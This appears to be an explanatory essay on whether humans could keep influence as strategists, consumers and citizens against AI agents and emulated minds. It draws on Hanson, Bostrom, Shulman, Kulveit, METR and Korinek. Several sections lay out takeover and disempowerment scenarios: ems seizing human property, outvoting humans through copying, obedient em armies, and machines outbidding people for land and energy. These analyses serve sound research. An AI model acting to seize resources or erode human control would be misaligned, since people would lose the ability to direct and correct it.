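# Could Humans Still Compete With AI or Emulated Minds as Strategists, Consumers and Citizens?

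## The claim, and what is needed to judge it

Debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and people's place in the world is mostly about jobs. But people also shape the world by deciding what firms, governments and armies will do, by buying things, and by voting, paying tax, fighting, striking and sometimes rebelling. Some economists and AI researchers argue that advanced machines would outcompete people in these roles too. They mean both AI systems and software copies of individual human brains, which the economist Robin Hanson calls ems. An em would be produced by whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

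If the argument is right, people who lost their jobs to machines could not count on remaining shrewd investors, customers businesses want to attract, or citizens whose government needs to keep them content. Otherwise, they might stop working but live much as wealthy retirees do now. "Outcompete" means something different in each of these roles, though.

### Strategist, consumer, citizen

A strategist picks aims and means for an organisation that has rivals: whether to enter a market, what to concede in a negotiation, when to move troops. People lose this role when organisations that leave such choices to machines do better than those that leave them to people. This can happen without anyone being dismissed, since the firms that rely on people may shrink. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies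 that give it up, possibly until they cannot compete at all. This could happen even if the machine were worse at some decisions, as long as waiting for a person's approval did more harm than the person's corrections prevented. But much of strategy, such as working out what the organisation is for, is hard to score, and skill at the parts with a clear right answer may not carry over to it.

A consumer obtains goods and, by paying for them, influences what producers make. People could lose either power and keep the other. Richer buyers might outbid them for land or electricity. Or people might keep buying everything they buy now but become such a small share of total demand that producers design for other customers. Those customers can include machines, since a data centre uses the same electricity whether it serves its owner's purposes or its own. People can also lose influence by buying whatever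 an AI assistant recommends, because they keep their money and get the goods but hand over most of the choosing.

As political actors, people compete with AI only indirectly, because no AI system has a vote. But machines could remove the government's need for people. Citizens' legal rights are backed by their ability to withhold taxes, military service and labour, and machines could weaken that leverage. For example, striking dockers cannot close a port that runs without them. Whether voting rights would keep their force once that leverage had gone is a question about institutions, and the answer is far from obvious.

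The argument extends beyond the labour market because work supports all of these roles. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and labour's share of GDP at around 60%, a figure that has barely changed in a century. Most households can influence what is produced because they have wages to spend. States need workers to run the economy, staff offices and armies, and pay taxes. Most strategic positions are also salaried jobs. The link between work and these roles is not logically necessary, since a pensioner who lives on dividends earns no wage but is still a customer, a taxpayer and a voter. But pensioners live in a society that depends on other people's work, and nobody has seen what happens when almost everyone lives without a wage.

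### Richer with a smaller share

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 70 of them. Later, it produces 2,800 units and people consume 140, only 5% of output. People's living standards have doubled, while the rest of output has grown nearly 90-fold, from 30 units to 2,660.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. It would be easy to miss while it was happening. If output grew by 30% a year, it would multiply by 28 in about 13 years. Human consumption would meanwhile rise by 5% to 6% a year, which would feel like a boom. At the 3% growth that rich countries regard as healthy, output would take more than a century to multiply by 28.

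Absolute disempowerment is the harsher case, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs or protect themselves. Rapid growth does not rule it out. If people's money income doubles while the price of food, housing and energy triples, they can afford a third less of these necessities, however cheap everything else has become. Kulveit and colleagues name land, energy and raw materials as resources for which AI systems might outbid people. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute, but only where supply cannot keep up with the new demand. How often that would happen is a question for economics.

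Kulveit and colleagues think the relative kind is bad in itself, because even if nobody's quality of life fell, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to ends of its own choosing. A reader who cares mainly about living standards may well not mind it if those standards double. Consumption is also a flawed yardstick, because the 5% figure means little unless we know who directs the other 95%. The 30 units that people do not consume today go largely to investment and government purchases, which people also control. Similarly, the 2,660 units in the example might all go to machines that human owners direct. Humanity as a whole would then have lost no control, though the great majority who owned no machines might have lost nearly all of theirs.

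### Authority on paper

The question "Who directs it?" has a legal answer and a practical one, and the two can differ. If a minister signs every order that an AI system drafts, the minister is legally the one who decides. Whether that is true in practice depends on whether the minister could refuse an order, get a different one or replace the system without consequences the ministry couldn't bear. The approval rate doesn't settle this, because a minister who approves 99 drafts out of 100 may be powerless, or the drafts may be very good.

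Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. People and institutions hand over decisions one at a time because the automated system looks more capable or more reliable. Each step can be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. Their standard for effective influence is sensibly modest. People need the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, contest decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but they do not have to supervise every action or understand every component. By that standard, delegation alone does not show that people have lost influence. Shareholders, for example, delegate to managers and keep control as long as they can dismiss them.

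The same paper represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1 and acknowledges that the number has no calibrated scale. This makes the claim hard to test. Economists can measure a share of spending, and election officials can count votes, but effective influence can be observed mainly when somebody tries to use it against resistance.

The whole claim therefore requires that machines be good enough at a role, that organisations give it to them, and that people then be unable to take it back without ruinous consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that support for one step in such a chain does not carry over to the next. If a program beats human negotiators in a laboratory, that shows it can negotiate, but not that a firm would let it close deals or that the firm's owners would be unable to reverse that decision later. Conversely, a company that keeps people in charge today may be doing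 so because the machines are still too weak, so it may not keep them in charge next year.

### The two competitors

Developers train an AI system on data, and the result need not resemble any human mind. An em, or emulated mind, would begin as a copy of a particular person's mind. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction.

An em is easy to confuse with a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one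 up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Emulated minds and AI systems might compete with humans in different roles. An accurate emulation of a person would have that person's skills, and presumably their tastes, loyalties and sense of being owed a vote. It would therefore be a consumer and want to be a citizen from its first day. An AI system might have no such wants and compete only as a strategist, or as a buyer on someone else's behalf.

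Both are software, however, and their operators can do things with them that nobody can do with a person.

- **Copy them.** A good general takes decades to train, and there is only one of each. Once a program can do the job, another copy costs only the computing power to run it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that this model can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, and even more than a thousand. Copies also share their faults, so an error in one is likely to be an error in all.
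- **Run them faster.** The same model has a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. A person cannot buy a quicker brain at any price.
- **Pause them.** People have to eat through a recession. A paused program needs little more than storage space, so its owner can wait for better times.
- **Restore them from a saved state.** A soldier who dies is gone, while an operator who has kept a backup loses only what the program learned after the backup. That makes risks acceptable that no human would take.

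Copying is also awkward for any rule that counts heads. If ems could vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election.

### Where AI stands

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers first record how long skilled people take to complete each task in a large set. They then fit a curve that estimates a model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, so the model's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded on around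 a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and finds some abilities still growing exponentially. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon on METR's original plot doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon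 trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Most of these tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a strategist's work is rather different. Newsroom America reports that METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward behind the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and a strategist's success is often both.

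In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) goes further, comparing horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use in their own research. For an 80% chance of success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on a conversion from a general index of AI ability, and critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, these weaknesses probably don't explain all of so large a gap. METR makes a similar but milder point, that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse when the work is messy. Running a company is among the messiest kinds of work, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can run one for a working day.

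Another check is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that people had done for money and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 with the announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In these projects a client has already decided what to ask for, so the index tests how well an agent carries out somebody else's plan and is weaker evidence of how well it can choose one.

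### Where brain emulation stands

Emulation is at a much earlier stage. Zanichelli and colleagues break the problem into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a working model from both. Mapping has moved fastest. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest connectome so far by number of neurons. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, some 400 times as many, and researchers are still working to map part of one. The human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many as the fly's nervous system, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling them as out of reach.

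Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. That figure is surely too low for present methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate and people must spend longer correcting the computer's tracing.

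Most wiring diagrams also lack the molecular detail that determines how strongly one cell affects another, and nobody can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its structure. Recordings of brain activity would help fill the gap, but no one has captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. These gaps limit current models. Those of the roundworm reproduce particular behaviours, and those of the fly reproduce the activity of circuits that biologists already understood. Engineers have used large computer clusters to run simulations approaching the human brain in size, with much simplified neurons, so scale is less of an obstacle than the lack of data about what to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

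Researchers can therefore measure how well AI systems bargain, advise and buy. No ems exist, so any view of how they would compete rests on reasoning from what a copyable mind could do.

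## The emulation scenario: reasoning from minds that can be copied

Most of this reasoning descends from Hanson, who set out its core in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposes that intelligence is so hard to design that engineers learn to copy a brain before they can write an equally capable program. They would need to understand only the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, and record how those parts connect. Similarly, programmers can move old software to a new machine without knowing how it works.

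In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) still expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived. AI is now far ahead of emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. The scenario therefore looks unlikely as a forecast, but it also tries to work out in detail what copying does to markets, elections and armies. Operators can copy AI agents too, so some of this analysis may apply to them, though the parts that rely on ems having human wants may not.

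### One lawyer who agrees to a copy

Hanson's main example is an em who works as a contract lawyer. She has no special wish for more company, but someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, her job and anything else that only one of them can have, and the copy would start from nothing. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which mostly means earning enough for some minimum standard of living.

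An emulated lawyer can borrow the money to copy herself. Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that the computer to run an emulated one costs $10,000 a year, and that she would want $5,000 more for a life she could accept. A lender can buy the computer because the copy's earnings will easily repay the loan, so she makes copy after copy. Fees fall as the new lawyers compete for clients, but another copy is still worth making until earnings fall to $15,000. If another emulation will accept $11,000, its copies take over the trade and earnings fall again. By then, a human lawyer who needs $20,000 for food and rent has left the profession.

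Most ems could find all this repellent without changing the result, because a few willing ones are enough, provided they are too numerous to agree to keep wages up. The number of lawyers rises, but many of the original lawyers lose their work, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of one person. In a trade where no em has experience, a copy can take out a loan to learn it. Hanson admits that early ems would have poor bodies or none, so cleaners would keep their jobs longer than programmers, and that a family of identical minds might do badly at creative work. In the 2016 book, he expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities, once ems copied from about 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

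Few people today would choose to live on so little, which looks like a limit on the whole process. Hanson's answer is that those who refuse leave few copies. Each round of copying favours capable minds that value life even when it is hard, and lenders speed this up by looking for the candidates most likely to repay. The selection isn't for poverty as such. Ems who are shy of copying end up with little of the total wealth, but so do ems who copy themselves wildly because they enjoy the company. The values that spread are those that earn a lineage the best long-run return, counting what it spends on new copies, on training and even on rest. They would probably include an easy attitude to deletion. An em who regards it as no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take gambles that other ems refuse. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2004 that unrestrained competition of this kind could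 eventually remove happiness and consciousness too.)

The wage argument applies ordinary economics to a supply of workers that can grow unusually quickly, and it is hard to fault if copying is cheap and legal. It is simpler for AI agents, because software with no wants of its own will work for its running cost, so the argument doesn't depend on finding a lawyer willing to work for that little. The argument about values applies less well to AI agents, because developers choose how to train them and can override what the market would have selected, at least for a while.

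Humans would also matter less as consumers in this economy. In the comments under a review of the book on Econlib, Hanson explained that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. He also expects ems to do much of their buying as clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, so a manufacturer would have about a thousand large customers and several billion small human ones.

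### Two point seven years a day

*The Age of Em* takes 1,000 times human speed as typical and calls a mind running at that speed a kilo-em. A kilo-em can do about 2.7 years of thinking in a day. If a human negotiator sleeps on an offer for eight hours, a kilo-em has the equivalent of 11 months to consider its reply. For a kilo-em, a board that meets weekly meets once every 19 years. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware.

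Hanson estimates that an em's running cost rises in proportion to its speed, so a kilo-em costs about as much as 1,000 ems that think at a human pace. The slower ems are better value when a problem divides into parts, but the kilo-em is better when each step depends on the last, as in a negotiation or a battle. Hanson therefore expects managers to be among the faster ems.

The rest of the world would not speed up with the ems. A factory that takes a month to build would keep a kilo-em waiting for what feels like 82 years, and a strategist who needs to know how customers like a new product would have to wait for the customers. According to the 1994 paper, great speed would therefore probably not be worth its price at first, while most colleagues and machinery still ran at human pace. Speed would become more valuable as ems dealt more with one another. Humans would then be shut out of strategy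 because every important conversation would end before they could join it.

Copying also lets ems bargain in a way that people cannot. Two ems who distrust each other can each put a temporary copy into a sealed computer. One copy tells the other everything it knows, the computer releases a single yes or no, and the operators delete both copies. A firm could use this method to prove that it had a better offer elsewhere without revealing the offer. Ems would keep this advantage even if they ran at human speed.

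### People as owners

Hanson doesn't expect humans to starve. Ems need hardware and borrow to pay for it, so much of what they earn goes to hardware owners and lenders. Humans own everything at the start. If they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, Hanson argues that most could stop working and still grow richer. In 1994 he advised people to diversify and suggested letting them swap part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. To help those who would otherwise lose, he preferred taxing ems to banning them, though he noted that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

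How much richer people would become depends on growth. *The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month. If savings of $10,000 grew as fast as that economy, they would be worth about $41 million after a year. Somebody with no savings would still have nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Econlib review, thinks this growth rate is absurd. He expects zoning, regulation, scarce resources and the tasks that ems do badly to hold growth back, and would be amazed if ems doubled the world's present annual rate. At a doubled rate of about 6% a year, the same savings would reach $10,600. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people could have made the same objections before farming and before industry, and that each time the obstacles were eventually overcome. That is a fair answer to the claim that such growth is impossible, but it gives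 little support for a doubling time of one month. It also leaves open whether the owners' income would keep up with the price of land and energy, which economic models such as Anton Korinek's examine.

The owners must also keep their property. Hanson compares people in the em era to retirees. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their houses, partly because they have friends and relatives among them and partly because doing so would threaten the laws and banks that everyone relies on. If people and ems shared the same courts, banks and friendships, ems would have similar reasons to leave human property alone. The 1994 paper concludes that the way to keep the peace is to integrate ems into ordinary society rather than banish them or treat them as property. Hanson partly concedes a weakness in the comparison, which is that today's workers expect to retire but no em expects to become human.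 Ems would therefore want a rule that protected retired ems, and they could easily write one that excluded people.

Caplan's main worry is how much time ems would have to seize human property. If they lived through millennia in each human year, and each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing it, he puts the chance of seizure at around 40% a year. That requires about 100 generations in a year. With 1,000 years of em time and 25 years to a generation, there would be only 40, and the chance would be 18%, or a third over two years. The assumption that each generation poses an independent risk matters more than the exact figure, because a settlement that had already lasted 2,000 em years might be safer than a new one. Even so, a person with 40 years to live would need the settlement to last 40,000 em years.

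In his reply, Hanson concedes that he offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what would happen after the em era, which would last a year or two. When Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had given a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year, Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also raise the problem of time in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They argue that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept occurring at historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. They conclude that people would be secure only under a peace far more stable than any so far.

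Caplan also disputes Hanson's description of such people as marginal, since a class that owned nearly everything would be in charge, much as shareholders are. Hanson replied in the comments by asking how much control shareholders have over public companies. The speed of emulations gives more reason to doubt that control, because a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would experience a thousand years between annual general meetings.

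### A million votes in 20 days

One em that doubles its numbers every day passes a million copies on day 20 and outnumbers humanity on day 33. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a voting majority of copies would control welfare payments and the system of property rights, so the human owners described in the previous section would keep their wealth only as long as the new majority allowed it.

The number of ems can double daily only if the hardware to run them does too, and even the economy Hanson describes grows much more slowly than that. At one doubling a month, one em would take 20 months to become a million. Running ems slowly would be a cheaper way to pack an electorate. Hanson thinks an em's running cost stays proportional to its speed down to about a millionth of human speed, so the money that runs one em at human speed could run a million very slow ones. Polling day would seem to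 each of them to last less than a tenth of a second, but they could still vote if they had decided beforehand.

According to a comment in *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, many people believe that everyone should have a vote, that almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and that nobody should be able to buy an election. It is hard to keep all three principles if people can pay to copy minds. Each of the proposed voting rules gives up or weakens at least one of them.

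Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, with close monitoring to prevent cheating. A million ems running at a millionth of human speed would then share one vote, so nobody could gain votes cheaply by running many slow copies. But a participant in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened on the forum LessWrong, noticed that speed costs money, so votes would follow spending. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would also presumably have 1,000 votes to a human's one.

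Shulman and Bostrom suggest instead that an em who makes copies might have to share its vote with them. They argue that if people could duplicate themselves at will, they would surely change the constitution, and that a rule people would accept for themselves isn't prejudice when it applies to ems. But copies grow apart, and two that had disagreed about everything for a century would still have half a vote each. Participants in *Ideas wanted* considered giving a copy its own vote only after it had diverged from the original, much as children wait 18 years for theirs. Others objected that designers could make ems that never really diverged, or that diverged just enough to qualify.

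A reader in *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, proposed giving a fixed number of votes to each "citizen unit", meaning a person and all of their copies. The unit would govern itself and pay for its own members. This removes the reward for copying, but other readers asked who would protect a member whom the rest of the unit abused or wanted to delete. If such members could leave and form their own units, people could again gain votes by copying themselves, unless the state limited departures.

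The remaining option is to control the copying. Bostrom and Shulman say that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They mention bonds that parents would post before creating offspring, quotas, and limits on the political power of illegal copies. The same controls would be necessary to preserve a basic income. If every em could claim an equal payment, the payment would fall towards what an em needs to live, which is less than a person needs. Enforcing these controls would require surveillance, since the authorities would have to know what was running on any privately owned computer powerful enough to hold a mind.

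Suppose the vote-sharing rule worked perfectly and all ems descended from 1,000 people. Ems would have 1,000 votes against billions for humans. But ems would do nearly all the work, including policing and running the computers that counted the votes, so the human majority would last only as long as ems chose to respect it. Shulman and Bostrom recognize this problem, and one of their answers is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. They also argue that if digital minds took 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%, people might still be nearly as well off as if they had everything, because the total would be so much larger. They leave partly open whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent to such a bargain.

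### War between groups that do not fear death

In his 1994 paper, Hanson saw no clear military consequences of ems beyond the danger of any sudden change, and he treated soldiers with backups as another case of labour getting cheaper. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), thinks ems would change war much more.

Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. Markets would favour such groups because an operator can save an em at its sharpest, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Where wages barely cover costs, even a modest advantage for these groups would leave ems who mind being deleted unable to pay for their own existence.

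Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Each inhabitant therefore faces a 90% chance of death, which deters them from attacking if they care about their own survival. To a superorganism, the same loss resembles the deletion and replacement that happen every day, because it can make new copies of the dead as soon as it has hardware to run them on.

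A population cut to a tenth of its size needs about 3.3 doublings to recover. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, that takes roughly 100 days, while a human population growing by 1% a year would need some 230 years. But the 100-day figure holds only if the survivors can still double every month after a war that has destroyed most of what they had. They would need working chip factories, power stations and undamaged saved copies. In Shulman's scenario they build the new hardware with the spoils of war, but a strike that leaves nothing of the enemy would leave few spoils. Bostrom and Shulman later suggest, more plausibly, that an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its production.

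The scenario also has only two powers. A third that began at a tenth of the attacker's size would be its equal the day after the strike, and might act before the 100 days were up. A group can also care about losing even if its members don't mind dying. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to fear the destruction that war brings even if they don't fear death. So threatening to kill a superorganism's members may not deter it, but threatening to wreck what it exists to achieve should. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about criminal law, where courts might have to aim penalties at a group's goals or at whoever created it.

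The same loyalty could make peace easier to keep, and Shulman gives this as much attention as the war. If two rival states were each run by copies of one trusted mind, they could form joint inspection teams and send them everywhere to look for forbidden weapons. Every inspector would see the same sensor data and have an independent way to raise the alarm. Their messages home would be public and too short to hide a code. The teams would regularly revert to an earlier saved version of themselves, forgetting any secrets they had seen, so each state could admit them without revealing its defences. With enough partners, the arrangement could grow into a single world authority. Shulman notes that similar methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

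Bostrom and Shulman call such enforcers "treaty bots" and add that each side must be able to tell whether the other has hidden a flaw in the design. If the weaker side can't, it might design the bot and let the stronger side inspect it, but it would then need the skill to build one that works. A government that relied on human experts might be unable to detect hidden flaws or to build a working bot. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that treaty bots would help rivals reach an agreement in the first place.

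### Stolen minds

All of this depends on who controls the computers. Hanson warned in 1994 that an em who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slavery. Bostrom and Shulman extend the point to countries. If much of a state's wealth consists of skilled minds, a thief could take that wealth by copying them once, and software piracy would amount to kidnapping.

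Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risk depends mainly on computer security. If owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, they judge emulation comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. A thief could immediately use stolen computing power to run loyal workers or soldiers. Their advice about openness also depends on security, since publishing the technology would make it safer if computers were secure and perhaps more dangerous if they were not. They tentatively favour openness.

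They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had argued in 1994 that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, since cheap hardware would let the first few dozen ems fill almost every job before anyone else could enter. If they are right, the risk from ems' eventual arrival has grown each year as processors have improved.

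### Docile ems and absent regulators

Caplan's most damaging objection is about which people would become ems. Hanson predicts how ems would behave from how people behave, but he also says that nearly all ems would be copies of a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks on Econlib why those choosing wouldn't pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias that Caplan thinks at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if such people were chosen and their copies treated as slaves.

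Caplan's reasons are partly legal. According to *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, he expects most people, and therefore their courts, not to regard ems as human, and people would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. In *Robin's Turing Test* on Bet On It, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend money frightening them.

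In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets such work out of people by threats. Pain seems to motivate only routine physical labour. He also points out that workers have varied a great deal in how much they submit to. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and they were still recognisably human. This is a good answer about torture but a weaker one about docility, because a person can be brilliant, hard-working and obedient, and an owner ordering a million copies needs to find only one such person.

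Caplan thinks docile ems would pose no serious threat to humanity. They would not want to vote, and they would hardly be consumers. But each would obey its owner, and a general with a million obedient soldiers, or a company with a million obedient strategists, threatens other people whatever the soldiers and strategists want. In that version of the scenario, most people would lose influence to the few who own ems.

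Hanson also assumes weak regulation, arguing that a country that banned copying would fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman likewise expects nations to drop their restrictions or be overpowered by those that never had any. Only strong global coordination could stop this, and *The Age of Em* treats the surveillance such coordination would require as hard to manage.

That is hard to reconcile with the hope that people will live on their investments. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's version of this future as also combining low regulation with strong protection of property. Some authority would therefore have to make a vast population of poor, fast-thinking ems repay their loans and respect the shares held by a few billion idle humans, yet be unable to limit how many copies anyone makes. Governments have sometimes been strict about property and lax about almost everything else,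 so the combination is possible. But an authority strong enough to protect the owners could probably also limit copying, and then wages need not fall so far. Without such an authority, wages would fall as Hanson describes, and the owners would have little to protect them besides their friendships with ems.

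## Economic models of people and machines sharing scarce resources

The human owners in Hanson's scenario live on what ems pay them. It is less clear whether such an economy needs human customers. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, calls the common assumption that it does a fallacy. Many people reason that if machines did all the work and nobody earned a wage, nobody could buy what the machines made and the factories would close.

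Economists usually treat people as agents and machines as objects, so they count a worker's bread as consumption but a robot's electricity as a cost of production. Korinek instead treats both people and machines as supplying labour and absorbing resources that maintain, improve or multiply them. If robots build power stations and chip factories for more robots, there is therefore demand for everything they make. In a second set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he adds that machines can absorb resources, and so create demand for them, without being conscious.

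Some experiments fit this picture. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents needed energy to keep running, and they produced things, traded and supported one another without any economic instructions. But the experimenters had built the scarcity into the agents' world, whereas real AI systems have owners who pay for their electricity.

Even if an economy could run without human buyers, today's firms might still suffer from losing theirs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a sector where a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the fall in sales, because the worker also shopped at its rivals. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, unless their owners spend enough in the sector to replace the lost sales. Suppose a machine does a $100 task for $40, and the displaced worker spends $45 less in the sector. The owners save $60 and must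 spend three-quarters of it there to fill the gap. If the machine cost $60, they would save only $40, and even spending all of it there would not be enough. This calculation leaves out spending by the machine's suppliers, which is what matters for Korinek's argument. Both arguments can be right, because restaurants can lose customers while chip makers gain them.

People also supply savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund some of the investment in automation, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can shrink the savings that fund it. They define "breakaway" as the point where saving from the income of capital and AI labour covers the cost of further automation. Automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even when it lowers output, because it moves income towards the owners whose savings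 fund more automation. After breakaway, automation no longer needs workers' savings, but all of those owners may still be human.

### Who owns the land

In the simplest version of Korinek's model, people and machines do the same work on a fixed amount of land:

Y = T^a (Ah Lh + Am Lm)^(1-a)

Y is output and T is land, which stands for anything whose supply can't grow, such as some energy sources. Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivities. In a competitive market, landowners receive the share a of output as scarcity rent. As in Thomas Malthus's theory of population, each group grows when its members get more than their subsistence cost and shrinks when they get less. The model then gives the number of people and machines that the land can support permanently.

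Suppose a = 0.5, T = 1, Ah = 1 and Am = 4, so that a machine does the work of four people, and each person or machine needs 1 unit of output to keep going. Without machines, the land supports 1 unit of people (a unit might be a billion), who produce 1 unit of output. Half of their income is wages and half is rent.

If these people get machines and keep the land, it pays to add machines until the last one produces only its own upkeep, which happens when output reaches 2. The land then supports 4/3 units of people and 2/3 of a unit of machines. The wage has halved because machines compete for the same work, and total wages are only 1/3. But rent has doubled to 1, so the land supports a third more people than before. The machines receive exactly their upkeep. Korinek observes that this outcome is equally consistent with people owning the machines and with the machines being free but having no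 wealth.

If machines own everything, the same land and technology support 4 units of machines and no people. Output is 4, twice as much as when people owned the land. A person could still find work but would earn an eighth of what they needed to live.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before machines exist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| People | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/4 |
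| People 5/9, machines 4/9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/8 |

The third row follows from the same equations and shows the point at which relative disempowerment becomes absolute. If people have 5/9 of the land, their population is the same as before machines, though they receive only a third of output. If they have less land than that, their population is smaller than it would be without machines.

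Ownership matters more as machines improve. If each machine did the work of 100 people and people owned all the land, the land would support about 25 units of people, almost entirely through rent, because their wage would be a hundredth of subsistence. In this example, a machine that did the work of only one and a half people would be no use even to landowners, because it would produce 0.75 units and cost 1 to run.

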